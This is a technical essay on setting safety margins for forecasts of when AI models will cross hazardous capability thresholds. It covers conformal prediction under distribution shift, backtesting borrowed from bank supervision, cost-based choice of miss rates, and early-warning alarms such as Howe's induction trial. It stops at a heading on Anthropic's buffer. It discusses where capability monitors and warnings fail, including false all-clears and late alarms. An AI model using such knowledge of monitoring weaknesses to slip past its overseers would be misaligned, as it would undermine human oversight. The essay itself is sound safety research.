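The losses in the table are worst cases, so the true loss could be much smaller. But a developer can't measure the distances from one record, so it can't calculate the guarantee it is relying on. Recency weights are most useful when conditions drift slowly. After a sudden break, even the latest error may come from the old conditions, leaving none from the new conditions to weight more heavily. A developer using twelve-month forecasts at Anthropic in early 2026 would have had this problem.

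### Guarding against any shift of limited size

Another approach is to assume only that the shift is small. Suppose the past errors are independent draws from one distribution, and the next error comes from another distribution within a total variation distance of ε. By the definition of that distance, the next error's probability of exceeding the margin is at most ε higher than it would be under the old distribution. A developer who wants a miss rate of at most α can therefore calculate the margin for coverage of 1 − α + ε, and the guarantee holds for any shift of at most ε.

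Nineteen errors support at most 95% coverage, so at the 90% level they can absorb a shift of at most 0.05. The margin becomes 2.2, the largest error in the record. In general, the developer needs

n ≥ 1/(α − ε) − 1

A 90% bound requires 49 past errors if the shift is 0.08 and 99 if it is 0.09. If the shift is 0.10 or more, no number of past errors is enough, because the developer would have to ask for 100% coverage.

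A distance of 0.05 is very small. Two bell curves with the same spread are that far apart when their averages differ by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The errors in the example record have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, so a rise of 0.09 doublings in the average error would use up the whole allowance. The errors have been rising by more than that, 0.11 doublings, with each forecast.

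The method is strict because it guards against the worst shift of a given size, in which all the displaced probability lands above the margin. Real shifts are usually less harmful. But in AI forecasting, the worrying shifts tend to move errors upwards, so the method may not be too cautious.

### Adjusting the miss rate after each outcome

The methods described so far need an assumption about the shift before the outcome arrives. Gibbs and Candès proposed reacting afterwards instead, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The developer starts with the miss rate it wants, α, and then uses a working miss rate that changes after every forecast:

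αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. If α is 10% and γ is 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next margin larger. A bound that holds raises the rate by half a point, so it takes nine successes to undo one miss.

With nineteen past errors on record, one miss lowers the working rate to 5.5%, and the next margin is the largest error in the record, including the latest. A second miss in a row lowers the rate to 1%. The record is too short to support that rate, so the margin is infinite for the next six forecasts.

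The method's main guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the data. The proof adds up all the changes in the working rate over T forecasts. The sum must equal the last rate minus the first, which gives

observed miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), taken at t = T

The working rate can't go far outside 0 to 1. Once it reaches zero the margin is infinite, so the next outcome can't be a miss and the rate rises again. Above 1, the bound always fails and the rate falls. The observed miss rate therefore differs from α by at most

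[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

After 20 forecasts with a step of 0.05, the bound on the difference between the observed and target miss rates is 0.95, which allows any observed miss rate from 0 to 100%. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 380 forecasts, which means 380 years of non-overlapping twelve-month forecasts or nearly 32 years of monthly ones.

The figure of 0.95 mostly allows for too few misses, which don't endanger anyone. For too many misses, the same argument gives a tighter limit of (α₁ + γ)/(γT). After 20 forecasts this is 0.15, so the observed miss rate is at most 25%. But the method stays within this limit partly by giving infinite margins after misses, which a developer can't plan with. A larger step tightens both limits but makes this problem worse. With a step of 0.5, a single miss lowers the working rate to −35% and makes the margin infinite for the next eight forecasts.

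*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory, beyond the long-run average, requires a fixed forecasting method and a fixed set of reference errors. Neither is sensible when conditions are changing, because the developer should be learning from recent data. Later versions also depend less on a single step size. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that runs several copies of the procedure with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have recently performed well. This can speed up the reaction to a shift, but the method still can't react until outcomes are observed.

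A developer preparing for a capability threshold cares most about having safeguards ready in time. Suppose its bounds hold for nineteen years and fail in the twentieth, when a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The observed miss rate is 5%, better than the 10% the developer accepted. The method would then enlarge the next margin, but the hazardous model would already exist, and someone might have stolen its weights or used it to cause harm. A weather forecaster who uses the method can make up for a bad day with many good ones because each day's harm is limited and separate. Later accurate forecasts can't undo a capability crossing, and bounds are most likely to fail in years when capability jumps.

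Adaptive conformal inference is more useful as an alarm. A developer could apply it to monthly forecasts of several benchmarks, where outcomes arrive quickly and one miss does little harm. If the working miss rate, which the method lowers after each miss, fell sharply, the developer would have a reason to distrust its longer-range forecasts.

### Correcting the errors for their trend

None of the weighting methods can give a finite margin larger than the largest past error. If errors are growing, the next one may well be larger than that margin. A developer can use the trend in past errors to forecast the next error, then calculate a margin from what the trend leaves unexplained.

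The straight line through the example record predicts a next error of 1.62 doublings. Subtracting the line from each past error leaves nineteen smaller errors, and the 18th smallest of these is 0.70. Adding 0.70 to 1.62 gives a 90% margin of 2.3 doublings.

This is too small, because the line was fitted to the same errors it is tested on. A fairer version starts with the tenth forecast and predicts each error from a line fitted only to earlier ones. This gives ten differences between predicted and actual errors, just enough for a 90% margin, and the largest is 1.03. The margin is then about 2.65, which raises the upper bound from 4.6 doublings to 5.65. If errors grow in proportion to the horizon, the earliest crossing moves from 11.0 months to 8.9, so the developer has to start six months of work on the safeguards in month 2.9 instead of month 5.

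The correction requires the developer to assume that the drift will continue along the line and that the leftover errors are exchangeable. There is some reason to doubt this, because eight of the ten leftover errors are positive. The line was usually still too low, perhaps because the drift is speeding up. A curve would fit better, but nineteen points are too few to determine which curve to use, and different curves could give very different margins. If the drift stops, the corrected margin will be larger than necessary and the developer will start on safeguards too early. Starting too late is usually worse, so the correction is still a reasonable precaution when errors have risen this clearly.

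A developer could also look for the cause of the drift. If forecasts fail because they ignore faster research, building the faster pace into the forecast is better than correcting for it afterwards. The developer then has to recalculate the past errors, as with any change to the forecast.

### Stating the assumption about the future

Every repair needs some assumption about future errors. Two worlds could have identical records up to today. In one, the next forecast is exactly right. In the other, a new training method makes the next error larger than the margin the developer has just calculated. The developer has the same data in both worlds, so any rule gives the same margin in both. If that margin is finite, it fails in the second world. Only an infinite margin is safe in every possible world, but a developer couldn't use it to decide when to start work.

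The developer therefore has to exclude some possible futures by judgement, and it should do so in terms that others can dispute. A total variation distance is a poor choice for this, because hardly anyone has an intuition about whether 0.05 is realistic. A multiple of the expected pace is easier to discuss and to compare with evidence such as METR's. In the example, a developer could multiply the forecast by the fastest pace it considers plausible and then add the usual 90% margin of 1.6 doublings:

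| Assumed pace, relative to the forecast | Upper bound at twelve months (doublings) | Earliest crossing (months) | Latest start for six months of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 | 11.0 | Month 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 5.5 | 9.2 | Month 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.6 | Month 0.6 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 4.8 | More than a month ago |

These multiples are METR's central estimate and the two values that would not surprise METR. They matter more than the choice between 90% and 95% coverage, which moves the crossing date by only 1.3 months. The calculation is a suggestion. Its 90% coverage holds only if the pace is no faster than assumed and errors around the new pace resemble those around the old one. It may also count some acceleration twice, because earlier accelerations caused some of the past errors. METR's estimate covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks, so a developer worried about another hazard,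 such as biological weapons, would need its own evidence about the pace of progress in that area.

Experiments on smaller models can show whether an assumption of this kind would have held at earlier increases in scale, but it may still fail at the next increase.

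## Testing the margin before relying on it

A 90% margin is a claim about future errors, so a developer can test it on outcomes that arrive after the calculation. In the example record, the 90% margin from the first nine errors is 0.5 doublings. If the developer had kept that margin, eight of the next ten errors would have exceeded it, including the last seven. Exchangeable errors would give a result this bad in about one in 1,700 records, according to the formula in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. Recalculating the margin after every outcome would have helped, but the margin would still have been too small for five of the ten errors.

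### A test procedure

1. Write down the forecasting method, the version of the benchmark, the miss rate, the formula for the margin and the number of misses that will count as failure. Give a dated copy to someone outside the team. The rule may include recalculating the margin after each outcome, but nobody may change the rule during the test.
2. Apply the rule only to outcomes that nobody knew when the developer froze it.
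3. Count the misses and compare the total with what a sound margin would produce.
4. Record the sign, size and date of every error, including those within the margin, and check whether misses come in clusters.
5. Include capabilities that never arrived, and count how often the rule would have started work on safeguards for them.
6. Measure how much notice the rule gave before each capability that did arrive.

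Replaying old data with nested cut-offs is faster than waiting for new outcomes, but the analyst already knows what happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, found this weakness in nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs. Researchers usually identify a sign after training ends and then look for it in saved copies of the model. The survey concludes that nobody should treat such signs as reliable until they have predicted outcomes in advance.

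The fifth step is necessary because a developer could avoid every miss by always forecasting that a crossing is imminent. The resulting false alarms show up only in cases without a crossing, which occur even among nearly identical models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on the random numbers used to start training. A test that included only the successful models could not measure false alarms.

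An alarm can also be accurate but too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms for responses in which a language model gets stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, the alarms detected 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started.

### Howe's trial on small models

In July 2026, Howe published the most direct trial of this kind found so far. Howe forecast when a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would learn induction during training. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, after seeing "A B", a model with this ability predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Before a network can do this, it develops an internal component that looks back at the previous word. Howe measured the strength of this component throughout training and raised an alarm when that strength passed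 a set level.

Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an invented language, with the same settings but different random starting points. The networks learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before a network learned induction, or about 15% of training, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the networks learned it. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

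Using 15 of the runs, Howe calculated a split-conformal interval with a target coverage of 90%. It ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, a 300-step span that is about a sixth of the range of actual times. The interval contained the event in all 15 of the other runs, but if all 30 runs are exchangeable, that happens about half the time. With 15 calibration errors, a 90% interval has to extend to the largest of them, and the largest error overall is equally likely to fall in either set of 15.

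The blind tests were more demanding. Howe published the frozen rule before the new runs existed and scored them once. In the first test, the networks were wider and the language had less repetition, and the interval covered 10 of 10 events. In the second, Howe replaced the language with another invented one, and the interval covered 9 of 10. But the pass mark for the first test was a lenient 7 of 10, which an interval with a true coverage of 60% would reach 38% of the time.

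To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, and five had only one layer, too few for induction. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

### What broke the rule

In the first language, looking back at the previous word was useful only for induction, so the component did not form in networks blocked from learning induction. Howe then built a trap language in which the previous word directly helps to predict the next one. This time the component formed in the blocked networks, and the alarm was false in all 10 blocked runs, as Howe had predicted.

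Howe repaired the alarm by requiring both the internal component and an early improvement in copying at the same time. The combined alarm did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the others. Across both types of language, it gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If these runs are independent, the false-alarm rate is at most about 9% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of blocked run that Howe built.

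The fixed interval failed for a different reason. The gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long when the learning rate (how much each training step changes the network) was halved, and 2.35 times as long when the batch size (the number of examples per step) was halved. A gap of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, but the interval ended at 1,125. The rule had passed its blind tests because neither of the changes in those tests had much effect on the pace of learning. In the cases where it failed, the forecast was too early, which is the safe direction, but a change that sped up learning could make it too late.

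Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the event came at about 1.19 times the alarm time, whatever the settings. Howe then froze an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and tested it at a new learning rate, where it covered 5 of 5 events. For an alarm at step 5,400, this interval runs from about step 5,990 to step 7,340, which makes it 4.5 times as wide as the original. The five observed ratios were all between 1.16 and 1.23, which is better evidence for the proportional rule than the interval covering all five events.

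Another part of the study shows the danger of tuning an alarm too closely to familiar conditions. It used networks that suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training data. Howe tuned one forecasting method to avoid false alarms. It gave 10,400 steps' notice under normal training, but that notice collapsed when Howe changed the training method. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but a confirmation test showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training.

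Howe tested the method on one ability in very small networks and does not claim that it works for frontier models. Researchers already knew which internal component comes before that ability, but they know of no such component for most dangerous capabilities. A frontier developer also has only one run of its largest model, with no blocked versions for comparison. Howe examined published models from three families and found that the component formed before induction in each. But each configuration had only one run, so Howe could not use these models to test forecasts for individual runs. The dated records of Howe's predictions are in the author's own public repository, not with a third party.

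The alarm would also give short notice. About two weeks is 15% of a 100-day training run, but the safeguards in the example take six months to build. The trial is therefore better evidence for the test procedure than for using this particular alarm to decide when to start building them.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A score of 9 out of 10 is only a rough measure of the true coverage. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends two confidence intervals for samples of 40 or fewer. One of them, the Jeffreys interval, puts the true coverage between 62% and 99%, with 95% confidence. The formula in most textbooks gives 71% to 109%, even though coverage can't exceed 100%. Combining Howe's first two blind tests gives 19 out of 20, for which the Jeffreys interval is 79% to 99.5%, so even that score doesn't rule out a true coverage of 80%.

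Telling 90% coverage from 80% takes many more forecasts. Suppose a developer sets the number of misses that counts as failure so that a true 90% margin fails the test at most 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the binomial distribution gives:

| Forecasts tested | Misses that count as failure | Chance that a true 90% margin fails | Chance that a true 80% margin fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
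| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 56% |
| 78 | 13 | 4.5% | 81% |
| 135 | 20 | 4.8% | 95% |

A developer needs 78 forecasts for a four-in-five chance of detecting a margin that fails twice as often as it should. With non-overlapping twelve-month forecasts, that would take 78 years. Short tests can still reveal a badly wrong margin, as in the example record.

Bank supervisors have the same problem with far more data. Banks forecast a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count how often losses exceed the forecast over 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an international standard for these tests, acknowledges that no single cut-off works. If five or more misses count as failure, an accurate model fails 10.8% of the time, while a model that misses on 2% of days passes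 43.9% of the time.

The committee therefore uses three zones. Up to four misses falls in the green zone and normally leads to no action. Ten or more falls in the red zone, and supervisors presume that the model is faulty. With five to nine, they presume that the bank should hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. The Basel Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps these boundaries and explains how to calculate them for other sample sizes. For twenty forecasts with a 90% margin, its cumulative probabilities would put the middle zone at four to seven misses and the red zone at eight or more. A margin that actually covers only 80% of outcomes would still land in the green zone 41% of the time, so a green result is weak evidence that a margin is sound.

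All these figures depend on outcomes being independent. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so they provide much less evidence than 52 independent tests would.

Shorter forecasts would provide more outcomes. The 1996 capital requirement covered ten days, but the Basel test uses one-day forecasts, partly because banks change their holdings over a longer period. A developer testing one-month margins could collect 78 outcomes in six and a half years, but passing that test would not show that its twelve-month margin was sound.

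### Signs of a failing margin

Counting misses detects problems slowly, so the developer should also check the errors for patterns. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, separates two requirements: misses should occur at the stated rate, and one miss should not make another more likely. A bank whose misses all come during one crisis can meet the first requirement and fail the second.

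**Misses on one side.** If a two-sided interval has five misses and all are underestimates of capability, the developer should switch to an upper bound calculated from signed errors. If misses were equally likely on either side, all five would be underestimates only one time in 32. With an upper bound, every miss is an underestimate, so the developer has to look at the signs of all the errors to detect bias. The margin already allows for a steady bias, but if the bias is growing, as in the example record, the developer should correct the forecasting method.

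With a 10% miss rate, a record of twenty independent forecasts has a 16% chance of containing two misses in a row and less than a 2% chance of containing three. Overlapping forecasts aren't independent. A developer that makes a twelve-month forecast every month could miss twelve times in a row because of one jump in capability, and should count those misses as one event but still respond. When a sudden change in the market causes a burst of misses, the Basel Committee suggests that supervisors may require a bank to update its model as quickly as possible. A developer should likewise stop relying on the old margin and plan for the fastest pace it considers plausible until it has enough errors from the new period to set a new one. Adaptive updating alone may react too slowly.

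**Errors that grow with scale.** The developer should plot the errors against compute, capability level and forecast length. If they grow in proportion to one of these, a proportional margin may work where a fixed one fails, as it did for Howe. A change in the benchmark can create the same pattern, so the developer should check for that first. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's suite and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecast that was exactly right on the old version would therefore appear increasingly too low on the new one as capability rose. If the errors still grow after these corrections, the developer shouldn't use the margin for a model larger than those in the test.

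An outcome far above the bound is more worrying than one just above it, but the developer should find the cause of every miss. Banks have to explain each of theirs, which might come from faulty data, an imprecise model, a change in the market or bad luck. A capability forecast could miss because of a scoring mistake, better elicitation or a new training method. Bad luck is the only explanation that leaves the margin unchanged, so a developer who blames bad luck should have to justify that conclusion.

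A long run without misses is not a reason to reduce the margin, because a margin that has a 90% chance of holding in each forecast still has a 12% chance of holding in all of twenty independent forecasts.

Any repair to the margin creates a new rule, which can't be tested on the outcomes that prompted the repair. For instance, the developer used every later error in the example record to set the trend-corrected margin of 2.65 doublings, and so can test it only on new forecasts.

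## Choosing how often the margin may fail

A margin is useful only if it sometimes lets the developer wait before preparing safeguards. An infinite margin never fails, but the developer would have to keep safeguards ready for every capability threshold at all times, which it could do without a forecast.

One measure of usefulness is how often the developer can rule out a crossing. Another is how much earlier than the central forecast the developer has to be ready. In the running example, this is 4.5 months at 80% coverage, 5.8 months at 90% and 7.1 months at 95%. At 99%, the developer has to be ready now. The last measure is how much those extra months take up engineers' time, delay products and restrict the company's own researchers. Safeguards built very early may also need rebuilding once the developer knows more about the model they are for.

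### The cost rule

Suppose that each month the safeguards are ready before a crossing costs one amount, and each month they are late costs another. Making them ready a day sooner saves a day of lateness if the crossing comes first, and otherwise adds a day of early cost. If p is the probability that the crossing comes first, the change is worth making as long as p × (cost of being late) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of being early). At the best date the two are equal. There, p is the miss rate, so

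1 − α = cost of being late / (cost of being late + cost of being early)

This is the pinball loss again, with the two costs as its weights. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) derives the same rule for users of weather forecasts, where each unit of protection costs C and each unit of unprotected exposure causes a loss of L. Each unit of missing protection therefore costs a net L − C, and the best quantile is (L − C)/L.

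If being late costs 9 times as much as being early, the rule gives 90% coverage. A ratio of 19:1 gives 95%, and 99:1 gives 99%, which takes 99 past errors when the example record has only nineteen. The table shows what different margins would have cost over those nineteen forecasts if each doubling of unneeded margin cost 1 unit:

| Margin (doublings) | Total cost at 9:1 | Total cost at 19:1 | Total cost at 99:1 |
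| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 210 | 1,090 |
| 1.1 | 29 | 47 | 191 |
| 1.6 | 27 | 33 | 81 |
| 2.2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

At a cost ratio of 9:1, using no margin leads to nearly four times the loss of the best margin, while using a margin of 2.2 instead of 1.6 adds only a fifth. A rough estimate of the cost ratio is therefore good enough when the ratio is moderate. In the 99:1 column, the loss for a margin of 2.2 appears low only because no past error was larger.

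The rule can also be applied in reverse, to find the ratio implied by a developer's choice. A developer that plans around its median forecast treats being a month late as no worse than being a month early, and one that chooses 95% treats it as 19 times worse. A regulator can ask the developer to defend that ratio. A ratio based on the developer's own accounts will probably be too low, because being early costs the company money while much of the harm from being late falls on other people.

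For a yes-or-no decision, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that the user should act when the probability of the event is at least the cost-loss ratio C/L, or equivalently when the quantile forecast at level 1 − C/L reaches the threshold. This rule requires the forecast to be reliable at the threshold. For example, when the 90% bound equals the threshold, the outcome must exceed it one time in ten. Conformal methods don't guarantee this, because their coverage is an average over all forecasts.

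### When being late could be catastrophic

The cost rule assumes that the second late month does as much harm as the first. With a hazardous capability, though, one theft of a model's weights in the first week could do most of the harm. Suppose one forecast in ten misses, and nine in ten misses cause a loss of 10 units while the tenth causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss is 101 units per forecast, and 99% of it comes from the large losses, which occur in one forecast in a hundred. A record of nineteen independent forecasts has an 83% chance of containing no large loss, in which case the developer would estimate an average loss of about 1 unit.

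Some of the theory linking conformal prediction to decisions leaves out the size of these losses. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study a decision-maker who wants the best result it can count on with probability 1 − α, which financial analysts call value at risk. They prove that it should consider only the outcomes inside a suitable prediction set and choose the action whose worst result there is best. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. In the running example, the 80% bound is below the threshold, so no outcome within the bound is a crossing and the rule is to wait, even if a crossing were a thousand times more harmful.

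*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst probability distribution consistent with the coverage. Suppose that starting on the safeguards means a loss of 1 unit and an unprotected crossing means a loss of 1,000. Even if the 90% bound is below the threshold, the probability of a crossing could be 10%. Waiting could then have an expected loss of 100, so the developer should start. Waiting would be justified only with a miss rate of at most 0.1%, which takes 999 past errors. A developer that expects losses on this scale should build the safeguards without waiting for the bound to reach the threshold.

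If the developer can put a ceiling on the loss, it can limit the average loss directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum, B, and never rises as the margin grows. The developer chooses the smallest margin m for which

[L₁(m) + … + Lₙ(m) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ the accepted average loss

Here Lᵢ(m) is the loss that past forecast i would have caused with margin m, and B is the largest value the unseen loss could take. If every miss counts as a loss of 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

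For the example record, suppose the loss is the number of doublings by which capability exceeds the bound, capped at 2, and the developer accepts an average loss of 0.15. The past losses can then total at most 0.15 × 20 − 2 = 1.0, which gives a margin of 1.4. If the cap is 4 instead, it alone contributes 4/20 = 0.2, more than the accepted 0.15, so no finite margin is enough. The developer would need at least 26 past errors to get one.

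Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in images of the gut. They calibrated it on 1,000 images to miss at most 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.9%. But the calibration record has to grow in proportion to the maximum loss, B, and nobody knows how large that is for a hazardous model.

### Why all-clears can fail more often than forecasts

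A forecast is an *all-clear* if its upper bound is below the threshold. With a miss rate α of 10%, a developer that makes 100 forecasts should expect about ten misses. If twenty forecasts are all-clears, all ten misses could be among them, so half of the all-clears could be wrong. In general, the share of all-clears that are wrong can be as high as α divided by the share of forecasts that are all-clears.

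The true share may be lower, because in some misses capability exceeds the bound but not the threshold. There is still reason to expect misses to cluster among the all-clears. All-clears tend to come from low forecasts, and a forecast may be low because the forecaster has overlooked something.

Infinite margins make the problem worse because they always hold, which raises the coverage, but never give an all-clear. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, point out that this is why reporting only the informative predictions inflates the share of errors. The effect can be large. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which more than 30% of the promising predictions were wrong, although the nominal miss rate was 1%.

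### Calibrating on dangerous cases only

A developer may care most about how often it gets a warning when a crossing really is coming. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, guarantee this for robots and driver-assistance systems by calibrating the alarm only on situations that turned out to be dangerous. Adapted to capability forecasts, the method works like this:

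1. Collect the past forecasts that were followed by a crossing within twelve months.
2. For each one, calculate how far the threshold was above the forecast. A large gap means that the danger looked remote.
3. Sort the gaps and take the kth smallest, with k calculated as for a constant margin.
4. Raise the alarm if the gap in the new forecast is no larger than this.

If the next dangerous case is exchangeable with the past ones, the alarm misses it with probability at most α. Suppose a developer has nine such cases and the largest gap is 1.4 doublings. To keep the probability of a miss at or below 10%, it should start on the safeguards whenever the threshold is at most 1.4 doublings above the forecast. In the running example, the threshold is 1.2 doublings above the forecast, so the developer should start.

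The guarantee still holds if crossings become more common, because the method uses only the dangerous cases. This helps if AI progress speeds up, but only if the crossings are no harder to foresee than before. The main obstacle is that limiting missed alarms to 5% takes at least nineteen dangerous cases, and few developers have seen that many crossings of any kind, let alone of hazardous thresholds. Developers could also count crossings of ordinary benchmark levels, if they are willing to assume that these are exchangeable with hazardous ones.

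Luo and colleagues also prove a lower limit on false alarms. With T dangerous cases and a missed-alarm rate of at most ε, an alarm based on ranking the cases must go off in at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of the safe ones. With nine dangerous cases and a 5% limit on missed alarms, it must go off in at least half of the safe cases.

In a test on a robot picking up objects, false alarms occurred in 11% of safe cases when the missed-alarm rate was 5%, and in 4% when it was 10%. Luo and colleagues then replaced the predictor's scores with random numbers. The missed-alarm guarantee still held, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

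An alarm can therefore meet its guarantee and still give worthless all-clears. Suppose that crossings follow 30% of forecasts and the alarm misses 10% of those crossings. If it also goes off in 10% of safe cases, 4.5% of its all-clears are wrong. If it goes off in 90% of safe cases, 30% of its all-clears are wrong, the same as with no alarm at all. A developer should report both how often the alarm misses crossings and how often it goes off in safe cases.

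### Guarantees for the all-clears themselves

Jin and Ren's remedy is to calibrate on past cases that would also have been selected. The developer puts each past case in the place of the new one, applies the same rule, and keeps the case if it gets an all-clear. The margin is then computed only from the forecast errors in the cases kept. In tests on drug discovery and health risks, this gave the intended coverage for selected cases, while ordinary conformal sets covered too few or too many. But if a fifth of forecasts are all-clears, a record of nineteen forecasts contains about four, which can support at most 80% coverage. Reaching 90% coverage would require about 45 past forecasts.

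*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the coverage to hold separately for each action, such as waiting or starting. This is difficult because changing the margin also changes which forecasts lead to which action. In a test on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and a target miss rate of 5%, the paper's method was the only one compared that met the target for every action. The average prediction set grew only slightly, from 3.25 diagnoses to 3.37, but sets of that size rule out, on average, less than one of the four diagnoses.

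The method could also be far too cautious when the record is short. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for independent cases, the coverage for an action exceeds its target by at most the number of actions divided by the product of n + 1 and that action's probability, where n is the number of errors in the record. If there are two actions and the all-clear is given a fifth of the time, nineteen errors put the limit for all-clears at 50 percentage points. That doesn't constrain a 90% target, because coverage can't exceed 100%. With 999 errors, the limit is 1 point.

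A regulator that receives forecasts from many developers could instead control the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of selected predictions that are wrong. Gazin and colleagues give two procedures for this, and Solomon, Roquain and colleagues look for the most powerful one in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026). Controlling this rate doesn't help a developer with a single forecast. Jin and Ren note that any valid conformal set already meets the requirement in that case, because an unselected forecast counts as zero errors.

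In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) cover losses of different sizes and distinguish the risk over all cases from the average risk per trusted case. Limiting the risk over all cases suits a regulator with a fixed limit on total harm, but a few very risky all-clears could account for all the harm allowed. If every all-clear is supposed to be low-risk, the regulator should limit the average risk per trusted case.

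Limiting the error rate among all-clears is harder than limiting misses, because a wider margin can raise that rate. If two of ten all-clears are wrong and a wider margin removes four of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 20% to 33%. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees for this kind of problem. They weaken if leaving out a single past case can move the cut-off. Suppose a developer has nineteen past cases and a 10% target, and leaving out one case moves the cut-off by at most one place in the ranking. The guarantee then allows an error rate of up to 19%.

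### Ways to narrow the margin

Better forecasts can reduce false alarms without weakening the guarantee, as better scores did in the robot test. Similarly, a forecast that distinguishes quiet years from turbulent ones lowers the bound in quiet years. But the developer shouldn't choose a forecasting method by comparing margins on the same record used to set the margin.

**Shorter horizons and more frequent evaluation.** A developer that needs six months to build safeguards has to rule out a crossing only for those six months plus the time until its next review. If errors grow in proportion to the horizon, the running example gives:

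| Time between reviews | Months the bound must cover | 90% upper bound (doublings) | Can wait (threshold 4.2)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 7 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 3 months | 9 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 6 months | 12 | 4.6 | No |
| 12 months | 18 | 6.9 | No |

More reviews also mean more chances to be wrong. If each of four quarterly all-clears has a 10% miss rate, up to 40% of years could include at least one miss. To limit this risk, the developer can set a miss rate for the whole year and divide it among the reviews.

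The cost rule gives a different miss rate for each action. Cheap preparations, such as designing the safeguards, justify a lower miss rate than expensive ones, so they should start sooner. Suppose the six months of work are two months of cheap design followed by four of expensive building. If the developer finishes the design early, it can postpone the decision to build from month 5.0 to month 7.0 with the same 90% coverage, and base that decision on two more months of evidence. Finishing the design early doesn't make up for starting to build too late.

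The developer has to assign a miss rate to each response in advance. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the standard guarantee doesn't hold if the developer chooses the miss rate after seeing the data. The guarantee does hold for a method based on *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the errors are exchangeable. An e-value therefore reaches 10 at most one time in ten. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) uses e-values to give bounds at every miss rate at once, so a developer could choose one later.

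That freedom requires larger margins. To compute one simple e-value, the developer scores each error as exp(3 × error) and divides the newest score by the average of all the scores, including the newest. For the example record, this raises the 80% margin from 1.1 doublings to 1.9 and the 90% margin from 1.6 to 2.3, and makes the 95% margin infinite. Other scores would give other margins, and the developer would have to choose the score in advance too.

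*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a related use, where the user first fixes the largest usable prediction set and then reports its coverage. In the example, the developer can wait only if the margin is below 1.2. This e-value guarantees no coverage for a margin that small, whereas the ordinary rule guarantees 80% coverage if the developer committed to that level beforehand.

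## Comparing computed margins with the buffers in safety policies

Some developers have written buffers into their safety policies, but they chose the sizes by judgement and did not say how often they expected a buffer to fail.

The policies also contain evaluation intervals, which are easy to mistake for buffers. An *evaluation interval* is how far a model can advance before the developer has to test it again. A buffer is the distance between the test result at which the developer has to act and the capability threshold. The buffer has to be at least as large as the interval, because otherwise a model could pass one round of tests and be over the threshold before the next.

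### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

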